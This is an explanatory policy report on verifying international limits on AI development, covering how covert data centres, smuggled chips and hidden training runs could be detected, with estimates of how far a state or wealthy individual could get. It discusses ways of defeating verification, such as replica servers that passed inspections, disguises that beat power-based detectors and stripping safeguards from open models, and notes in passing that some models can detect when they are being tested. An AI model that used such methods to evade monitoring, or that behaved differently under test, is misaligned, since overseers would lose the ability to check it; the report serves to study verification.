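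At full load, 1.4 kilowatts per chip is probably too low to include cooling, although it is sometimes treated as doing so. Epoch AI usually multiplies the power used by computing equipment by 1.2 to 1.4 to allow for cooling and electrical losses at peak demand, which would bring the site to between 168 and 196 megawatts. As a rough check, the Colossus data centre in Memphis has about 200,000 AI chips of several types and an expected supply of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip with everything included. Therefore, 140 megawatts is a reasonable low estimate and 200 megawatts a high one.

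| Site | Power |
|---|---|
| Ajman data centre, as planned | 100 MW |
| 100,000 H100s, with cooling | 140–200 MW |
| One building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | 147 MW |
| Colossus, Memphis | 300 MW |
| Average of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States | 75 MW |
| Largest of those mines | 500 MW |

The hypothetical site would use enough electricity for well over 100,000 American homes, so its grid operator would almost certainly notice it. But the operator may work for the government that is hiding the site. Foreign agencies would have to obtain the operator's records secretly or estimate the site's power use from outside. Even then, a large, steady load would not prove that a site was training AI, since smelters, chip factories and chemical works also run day and night. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often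 power monitoring would mistake other activity for AI training.

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implied about 212 megawatts. Other estimates are less exact, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Its analysts once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building, which was unrealistic for its size.

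Smaller sites are harder to pick out. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s. A one-megawatt site uses about as much power as a large hospital or cold store and has similar-looking cooling equipment.

Newer chips also do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of computing power, or 1.2 kilowatts each. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by late 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 44 megawatts before cooling. A secret programme could therefore run more compute each year while staying below a fixed detection threshold in megawatts.

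### Networks, people, money and results

Network traffic gives outside observers little evidence of AI training, because chips constantly exchange updates to the model but nearly all of this traffic stays inside the data centre. Instruments that detect vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions can help to confirm a suspicion, but they have to be near the site, so they are of little use for searching a whole country.

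Tracking researchers is a better way to detect a secret programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if a group of them disappeared from public life. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. A similar halt in publication would reveal less in AI, because companies already keep much of their best work secret for commercial reasons.

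Spending also leaves records. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, so 140 megawatts would cost about $5.3 billion. Banks and auditors could notice the purchases, but a major power could fit the whole sum inside a classified budget. The sum is less than 4 per cent of what the Pentagon spent on research, development and testing in 2025.

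Finally, the finished model could reveal a secret programme. If a country's AI suddenly improved more than its declared chips and methods could explain, others would have reason to investigate. Scher suggests that outsiders test models for such gains, but they would need access to the model, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. A better algorithm could also explain the improvement. Detection at this stage may also come too late to stop a violator from getting the capabilities it wanted.

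Combining clues can identify a secret programme much more reliably than a single clue can. Suppose there are 1,000 large sites, one of which is secretly breaking a treaty. A check that correctly classifies 95 per cent of sites would probably flag the violator, but it would also flag about 50 innocent sites, so any flagged site would have only a 2 per cent chance of being guilty. If the site also failed a second, equally accurate check, the chance would rise to 27 per cent, and after a third to 87 per cent. These figures hold only if the checks are independent. Satellite images and power records might both be consistent with the same false account of a building, whereas someone who works there could contradict it.

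### The main methods of verification

Wasil and colleagues drew up an early list of ten methods in three families.

- **National technical means** need no permission from the suspected state. They list satellite images and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **Access-dependent methods** are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
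- **Hardware-dependent methods** use chips that report their location or any prohibited use.

States have long experience of monitoring each other from a distance. American treaties with Moscow, from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, allowed each side to use national technical means, such as satellites, and forbade interference with them. These methods might reveal a large building with the power supply of a data centre, but they rarely show what its chips are doing. To find that out, other states usually need a human source or permission to look inside.

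*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that governments could start inspections immediately if they agreed to them. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Inspections can therefore make up for missing technology, but inspectors may learn more than the host can safely reveal, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman described.

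Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. A developer might spread one training run across several smaller sites. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, most data centres had no AI chips, so inspecting every large one would waste effort and expose unrelated secrets. Fewer than 20 factories made the relevant chips. Tracking has to begin with the chips already in use, which governments would need to find, count and bring under supervision.

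Future chips could help by reporting where they are. A server would send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A host may accept this method because it reveals only a rough location. But the chip must prove its identity with a secret digital key, and current chips may not protect that key well enough against a government.

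A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines most of these methods. It would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered and monitored. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes adding a limit on memory to make it harder to spread a training run over many unregistered sites. The institute argues that tens of thousands of sites would need so many technicians that someone would report the operation. That is plausible for a very large network, though the institute's confidence depends on its own simulations.

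### Interviews and whistleblowers

Insiders can reveal what a project is for, which is hard to learn from a photograph. Suppose 1,000 people know about a secret programme and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If only 50 people know, as might happen if AI agents did most of the work, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

One existing model for rewarding whistleblowers is that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. A treaty would need to fund its rewards another way, because a state caught cheating may never pay a fine. Scher adds that offers of asylum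 should extend to a whistleblower's family.

Inspectors could also interview several employees and compare their answers with each other and with the site's records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff. It also allows short-notice "challenge inspections" that the host has no right to refuse, although no state has ever requested one. Lie detectors would add little. The CIA and NSA use them, but scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening.

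### Checking what declared chips are doing

A state could also break a treaty at a site inspectors already know about, for example by mixing a banned training run with ordinary work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely separate layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement because they aim to check what models, data and code a state has used, as well as where its chips are.

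In one approach, which resembles an audit, an operator declares every job its chips have run, and inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. They then add up the verified work and check whether the remaining chip time would have been enough for a violation. The draft treaty limits a training run to 10²⁴ operations. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 97 per cent of them, 216,000 remain. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, those hours are enough for about 3 × 10²³ operations, under a third of the limit. But if the same amount went unexplained every month, the total would exceed the limit during the fourth month.

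Operators will not want to show inspectors their models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a team led from Oxford, describes a way to check a computing job without revealing its contents. Equipment at the site computes a short digital fingerprint of the data and code as the job runs. The operator later sends the full data and code to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected. Computers there check that this material matches the fingerprint, test whether the job followed the rules, and report only the result. The neutral data centre must be secure against both governments, and nobody has built one.

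Electrical measurements could reveal work that an operator has not declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes an experiment with a sensor clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. The sensor recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running a model or training one. Software learned only what the permitted work looked like and flagged anything different. In a continuous test it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

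The approach improves on earlier systems, which learned from examples of forbidden work. According to Kimpson, two of those systems identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy in ordinary tests, but their detection rate fell below 50 per cent against some new disguises. The new method instead depends on an honest and complete recording of permitted work, and if that recording is corrupt, the monitor can fail without warning. The experiment used one chip and a model far smaller than a frontier model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. It produced one false alarm, which is too few to establish a rate, but if the same rate held across 100,000 chips, there would be more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

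*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in declared work when the chips update the model together. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses the power record to set an upper limit on how much undeclared computing could have taken place, whatever its purpose. This limit could help inspectors decide whether an unexplained gap is large enough to investigate.

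### What exists and what states must still build

Governments could already use satellites, intelligence, interviews and basic inspections. Most of the technical checks are still prototypes or designs, and estimates of when they could be ready differ. Scher and Thiergart thought one kind of secure device for existing chips could be ready in under two years. Harack and colleagues thought hardware placed outside the chips might take only several months of focused effort. Almost a year after their report, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) still offered only a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's traffic.

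New features inside chips would take longest to introduce. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, were the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, a total of five and a half to eight years. Each state would still have older chips without the features.

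| Method | Available now | Still needed | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Satellites, signals intelligence, human sources | Better ways to find small sites | No firm estimate |
| Inspections | Chip counts, cameras, challenge inspections | Agreement on access | Immediate once states agree |
| Chip tracking | Sales records, registries | A full count of existing chips, and secure location checks | Years for new chips |
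| Checks on declared chips | Experimental sensors, some security features | Trusted devices and a neutral data centre | Months to a few years outside the chip, 5.5 to 8 years inside it |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Laws and programmes from other fields | Safe channels and protection abroad | Little preparation |

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expected only limited verification even then. These are expert judgements about systems that no hostile government has tried to defeat. Negotiators would probably learn more from the first pilot schemes than from another round of estimates, and states could begin the pilots before agreeing on any limit.

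Even perfect checks on declared chips would miss hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* describes finding hidden chips as the weakest part of verification, because every other check starts with a known chip or building.

### Why research is harder to police than training

A treaty might also restrict research, since better algorithms allow developers to do more with the chips they have. Scher catalogued 28 mechanisms that could support such a restriction. Eight target secret projects, including whistleblowers, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve, such as resident auditors and AI systems that review code, apply to declared organisations. Five check how declared chips are used, and three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Some mechanisms are ready, but others need years of development, and Scher does not recommend adopting them all.

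Detection is difficult because useful experiments can be very small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimated the hardware the original researchers used. About half needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s are one 12,500th of the hypothetical site's compute and would draw about 11 kilowatts, compared with the site's 140 megawatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

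Inspectors would also have to judge what an experiment was for, which a limit on the size of training runs does not require. A small experiment might use the same amount of power whether it was testing a banned method or a permitted safety measure.

Barnett's figures leave out some of the computing that research requires. They cover the experiments in published papers, but not the failures that came before them or much of the later testing of ideas in larger models. They also exclude the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Successful projects have been using more hardware over time, and if the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. That would be easier to notice than eight, but it is still only 1 per cent of the hypothetical site. However, researchers under a strict limit would probably learn to manage with less.

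Small experiments can also eventually make large programmes harder to detect, by finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the size at which satellite searches become unreliable.

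Research still needs skilled people, and Scher expects that making it a crime would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. But governments could also use closer monitoring to suppress legitimate science or political opponents.

Watching for the results of secret research may be the most promising way to limit its benefits. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so developers usually need to test them at a larger scale. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for important methods that nobody has declared. This would not catch a state that did both its research and its training on hidden chips, but that state would need a much larger hidden site, which its rivals would be more likely to find.

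## How far could a hidden programme get, run by a state or by a wealthy individual?

A state could probably hide enough chips to train a capable model, but not enough to keep pace with the leading developers unless it also obtained their models or methods. A wealthy individual could afford a very large data centre but would struggle to hide it. The best evidence on how many chips buyers can obtain despite controls comes from China, where they have been evading American export rules that began in October 2022.

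### Chips that escaped export controls

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute and roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. One follows chips out of legitimate supply chains. The researchers listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and allowed for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. To account for smuggling that nobody had noticed, they guessed that investigators catch about 25 per cent of the total, based partly on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The result depends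 heavily on this guess. If, for example, 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really arrived, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.5 million at 10 per cent and under 190,000 at 80 per cent.

The other estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, assuming that in 2024 there were 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

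The supply-chain method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the market method gave 700,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached a similar figure, 452,000, but based it on an earlier CNAS estimate that Epoch AI also used.

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In one, prosecutors accused employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI counted the cases separately, but on 8 December 2026 US prosecutors connected them by charging a Chinese executive who they say worked on Megaspeed's behalf, according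 to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the new charges extend the Supermicro case. If the two cases involve the same chips, the alleged total could fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

The indictment also alleges that the smugglers installed replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had gone to China. Inspectors who only counted servers would miss this, so under a treaty they would need to check that the chips inside are real and working.

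Some of the chips may have reached China's armed forces. According to The Korea Times, prosecutors say that some of the customers had military ties and that one of the executive's companies develops parts for missiles and radar. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists contracts for AI servers at Chinese universities, including one that has supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state defence manufacturer.

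### What smuggling shows about covert programmes

Epoch AI estimated how many chips entered China, not how many a secret programme could use. Many of the sales journalists found were small, and one dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. For a covert programme, a single operator would need to gather tens of thousands.

China has also never agreed to the American controls, so its government has no duty to stop the trade. If it joined a treaty, inspectors would gain access to Chinese sites and dealers could no longer trade openly. A treaty could therefore let fewer chips through than the export controls have. But a government planning to cheat would not need smugglers. It could set aside chips that it had bought legally or made at home. Epoch AI's estimate leaves these out, along with chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

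*How to Catch a GPU* starts from chip production instead. Investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips made to the companies that own them, and could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million. That would leave roughly a million chips, about 5 per cent of the total, as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A real one would almost certainly be smaller, because one owner is unlikely to hold every untraced chip.

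A state with enough chips might be able to power them without using the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s. Teague and colleagues found that a state could in principle hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under water, but that other ways of hiding them would be much easier because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance.

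Even a successful hidden programme would be small compared with an open national effort. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculated in 2025 that a US government project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents, 40 times the median estimate of the number smugglers had brought into China.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The most detailed public attempt to model a covert AI programme comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. They register their chips, move them to data centres that both sides can audit, and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the mid-2030s they pause at "top-expert-dominating" AI, which can do nearly all mental work at least as well as the best human experts. The scenario is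 a recommendation, not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the project gives something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance.

The project's supplement on covert programmes considers a skilled Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal. It estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, assuming competent American enforcement and no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project says such a programme would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading developers had before the deal, and roughly a 10 per cent chance of reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040.

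Other accounts of the plan give slightly different figures. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write the scenario, says that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent untraced. This is just above the top of the supplement's range and is probably a rounded, pessimistic version of the same estimate. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, which is consistent with the range.

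The scenario assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 0.1 to 1.4 per cent is between 200,000 and 2.8 million. In the version in which China cheats, its secret programme has about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent. Thirty times that is 15 million, a plausible amount for one leading developer to have of the 200 million.

| Estimate | Amount | Share of world total |
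|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | About 1.3 to 7%, median 3% |
| Chips that investigators may be unable to trace (*How to Catch a GPU*) | About 1 million chips | About 5% |
| Hidden by China before a deal (AI Futures Project) | 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in 2029 | 0.1 to 1.4% |
| Untraced when a deal begins (Alexander) | 3 million H100-equivalents in 2029 | 1.5% |

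The project's percentages are lower than Epoch AI's, but they are reasonable if smuggling grows more slowly than chip production. The world's stock of chips is growing so quickly that a secret programme holding all 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by 2025 would have only about 0.3 per cent of the 2029 total. If smuggling grew as fast as production, the share would stay near 3 per cent, twice the project's upper figure.

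### Assumptions and objections

The 10 per cent figure depends on compute being the main driver of progress. Under the plan, governments would let legal developers add chips but restrict new algorithms, because a covert programme can copy an algorithm much more easily than it can acquire a data centre. Companies would also have to publish their research, which would discourage them from investing in methods that rivals could use at once. But published methods would also help the covert programme. Critics worry that someone will discover a far more efficient way of learning, perhaps one that works on modest hardware. The project replies that such leaps have been rare, and that people have long been thinking about brain-like designs without success.

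One reader asked why a covert programme in the scenario would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, when the pause begins only about a year before it would otherwise arrive. The project answered that half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would have been doing AI research at that point, so a secret programme with 500,000 would have one two-hundredth of that research compute. This answer assumes that researchers need large experiments to make progress, and it is weak if a few clever people with small clusters can make most of it.

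The estimate also assumes that a covert team could not use the excellent AI systems on the legal market for its research, because the companies running them would notice. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects to the amount of monitoring this would involve. Under the plan, at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers with a guarantee that their queries are not recorded. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) replies that the rules on chips resemble those already covering factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines. The comparison is fair for the chips but not for the monitoring of users, since pharmacists do not record people's conversations. Kokotajlo has said that the plan could still work with much more private use.

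The project thinks covert programmes would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had taken over most AI research, because a small team could then put capable AI systems to work immediately. It also estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or weaken badly before a covert programme could succeed. The deal is therefore more likely, by the project's own figures, to fail openly than because of a secret programme.

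By the cheating condition, a 10 per cent chance of success would deter any government that valued success at less than nine times the penalty, provided that every failure was punished. But a critic of the plan pointed out that China could gain from the deal even if its secret programme never finished, because the deal would meanwhile slow the United States. China would then risk little by running the programme as well.

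The advantage a hidden programme gives also depends on what AI others can legally develop. Under Plan A, a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would give China little advantage, because legal developers in several countries would have better AI. Kokotajlo concedes that the same cluster might put its owner well ahead if governments had instead stopped all AI development. A full ban therefore needs better detection than a slowdown.

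### How much one thirtieth of the compute slows a programme

Suppose a leading developer trains a model in three months. A programme with one thirtieth of the compute would need 90 months, or seven and a half years, to carry out the same number of operations.

Better algorithms would shorten the training run. If their efficiency doubles every year, the programme needs half as many operations after one year and an eighth as many after three. A run that starts after *t* years takes 90/2*ᵗ* months, so one that starts after three years takes about 11 months. The table adds the waiting time to show how many months after the programme begins the model would be ready.

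| Start of the run | No better algorithms | Efficiency doubles each year | Efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| After 1 year | 102 | 57 | 42 |
| After 2 years | 114 | 47 | 34 |
| After 3 years | 126 | 47 | 39 |
| After 4 years | 138 | 54 | 49 |

If algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, the programme's best strategy is to wait two to three years, and it would have its model in just under four years. A three-year pause would be over by then, but a deal meant to last until 2040 would still be in force. Slowing algorithmic progress therefore protects a long agreement much more than a short one.

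These figures are consistent with the AI Futures Project's longer estimate, because they cover a single run that reproduces a model the leader already had. To reach top-expert AI, a programme would need several further advances, each requiring experiments as well as a final run. Its chips would also wear out. One commentator on Plan A estimated that they last about five years, which is shorter than the 90-month run.

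A small programme may not get the full benefit of better algorithms either. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important innovations help small and large training runs by different amounts. A method that doubles efficiency for a leading developer could do much less for a programme with one thirtieth of the compute. The 11-month figure is therefore optimistic for the violator.

### Stolen, distilled and open models

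A state could avoid the long training run by stealing a finished model. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which warned that spies could steal closely guarded models or monitor them at today's best data centres. According to the report, even the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate, probably had the same weaknesses. In the example above, the thieves would save 90 months and match the leader on the day of the theft.

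But with one thirtieth of the compute, they could run only 10,000 copies as researchers if the leader ran 300,000. They would then fall behind again unless they kept stealing or the leader had agreed to pause development. A theft just before a pause would be especially valuable because the stolen model would stay near the frontier until the pause ended. Alexander says Plan A proposes to protect models with data connections so slow that copying one out would take decades, and with searches of everyone who enters or leaves.

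Distillation copies much of a model's ability without taking the file. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to a House committee in April 2026 cites a memo in which OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to do this. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* adds that Google, Anthropic and xAI have reported similar activity. The accusations come from competitors and an institute that favours a tougher line on China, but four companies have made them separately.

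Distillation needs access to the stronger model, so a developer can limit it by looking for suspicious customers or keeping the model private. It mainly helps a follower catch up, since the stronger model's answers contain what that model can already do. A covert programme with a small cluster could use distillation to get close to the best public model, but would need its own research to go further.

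A covert programme can use open models without stealing weights or getting access as a customer. Anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and continue training in private. According to Alexander, the latest open models cost more than $100 million to train, and their users pay none of it. In 2026, Alexander expected open models to match Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models within six to 12 months if trends continued. A later treaty could not recall models already released, so any hidden programme could start from the best open model available when the treaty took effect.

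Plan A would ban the training of new open models from 2030 but require companies to publish their methods. Anyone with enough compute could then build an equivalent, but a few servers would not be enough. Alexander admits that the ban is a real loss of freedom and worries that a government might adopt it without the requirement to publish. The plan also leaves a gap, because if researchers published a way to improve already downloaded models with little compute, small hidden groups could use it too.

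### What a wealthy individual could build

The richest people could afford to build a large AI data centre. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $17,700 each. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost $1.8 billion. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the bill to between $2.7 billion and $3.5 billion. Buildings, power equipment and staff would add more. More than a dozen people had fortunes above $100 billion in 2025, though much of that wealth was in shares they could not sell quickly or quietly.

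The table uses the same price per chip and assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Cost of chips | Operations in 100 days | How easily a private owner could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $142,000 | 3 × 10²² | In an ordinary office |
| 1,000 | $18 million | 3 × 10²⁴ | In a building with the power supply of a large hospital |
| 10,000 | $177 million | 3 × 10²⁵ | With difficulty, since satellite searches can find sites of this size |
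| 100,000 | $1.8 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | Hardly at all without a government's help |

About half of the published innovations that Barnett studied needed less hardware than the first row shows, so a rich person could pay for useful research without anyone noticing. They could also adapt an open model in private. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, they could train a model using more computation than outside estimates give for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and today's algorithms would produce a better model from that computation. The model could be dangerous if misused, but it would still be far behind today's most capable models.

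A private owner has fewer ways to hide a big site than a state does. A government can classify a building, tell the grid operator to keep quiet and stop the police from looking inside. An individual has to buy power from a company that may report them, and a court can order a search. Employees who want to expose a private project can go to their government, whereas employees of a state programme would have to betray theirs. The exception is an individual whom a government protects, but their programme is then hard to distinguish from the state's own.

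Rich founders have so far built frontier laboratories openly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had about as much compute as all the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China. Its data centre in Memphis attracted attention from residents, reporters and satellite analysts. Secrecy would make it harder to raise money from investors and recruit well-known researchers, even for a founder who could afford the chips.

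Spreading the work across many small computers would not help much. Alexander reports that the largest successful training run across separate sites reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, using specialised AI chips. Training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take between 5 and 10 per cent of all those in the world. This approach could become more practical if consumer devices become much more powerful, and Plan A suggests redesigning or capping these devices if production approaches twice its current level.

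Scher includes rogue academics and other researchers with few resources among the people who might break a ban. Scher thinks that if they made progress at all, it would probably be slow or come from an entirely new approach. Rich sponsors would improve their chances but could not guarantee a breakthrough.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo shows how far a wealthy private group can get with a secret weapons programme. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 followers in Japan, many more in Russia, and assets that some estimates put as high as $1 billion. It recruited people with scientific training and used front companies to buy chemicals and equipment. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a world war and wanted weapons of mass destruction.

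Aum's biological programme failed. It tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax and released both, but caused no known deaths. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, using a harmless strain used for vaccines. Neighbours complained about the smell, but scientists identified the bacterium only years later.

The chemical programme got further. Aum built a plant to make tonnes of the nerve agent sarin, but it never worked properly. In June 1994 members released sarin in Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police at first suspected a local man. Villagers near the plant complained about fumes that summer, and investigators later found traces of sarin in the soil. A newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995, and Aum destroyed most of its stock. In March, expecting a police raid, members made a hurried, impure batch and released it on the Tokyo underground, killing at least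 13 people and injuring thousands.

Aum stayed free to act mainly because nobody put the evidence together in time. Local officials, police and scientists each had part of it, and the police were wary of investigating a religious organisation. A private AI programme could benefit from the same delays. An electricity company, a customs office and a worried former employee might each notice something without any agency being responsible for comparing what they knew.

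The case also suggests that money is a poor substitute for skill, since Aum could buy equipment but could not make a dangerous biological weapon with it. A wealthy group trying to build frontier AI would face a similar shortage of experienced people. However, a group with Aum's aims would have little reason to train a frontier model today, because it could download an open one and ask it for the technical advice its scientists lacked. The number of people able to build a frontier model in secret is therefore a bad measure of how many could misuse one.

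### What reporting laws reveal

The EU and California already require developers to disclose some facts about very large training runs. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* notes that the model's developer must then notify the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, bans false statements about catastrophic risk, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

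At the rate in the table above, a training run on 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the EU threshold in 29 days and California's in 289. A run on 100,000 would pass California's in 29 days. The thresholds therefore cover the largest commercial runs but miss the small experiments where many new methods begin.

Better algorithms will also move powerful models below the thresholds. If efficiency doubles every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and about 6 × 10²⁴ in four. By then it would fall below both thresholds, though it would be just as capable. Lawmakers can lower the thresholds, but each reduction makes the rules apply to more small companies and universities.

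Both laws depend on developers reporting their own runs, so the reports would not help a regulator find a company that stayed silent. The duty to report is still useful because it makes concealment an offence. Investigators who find an undeclared run can act without first proving that the model is dangerous, and an employee who reports one can point to a clear breach of the law.

### Companies that keep their best models private

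A company can develop a model in secret without a hidden data centre by training it on chips that everybody knows it owns and letting only its own staff use it. This is usually legal and already happens to some extent. Mythos is a partial example, since Anthropic announced it but did not release it to the public. The December weaknesses in encryption came from tests of unreleased models.

Such a company could benefit from its model for months, for example by speeding up its own research, before outsiders learned how capable it was. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that companies are automating their own jobs first, and that it would be much better for the world if they automated those last. The danger is that a few executives, or a government working with them, would control abilities that nobody else could match or even assess.

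The EU's rules offer only partial protection, because the preamble to the AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. California goes further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But the companies write these assessments themselves, and a lot can change between summaries.

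Companies have reasons not to keep models private for long. A model that nobody can buy earns nothing directly, competitors may release something similar, and thousands of employees may know about the private model. These pressures would weaken if the model was worth more to the company for doing research than as a product.

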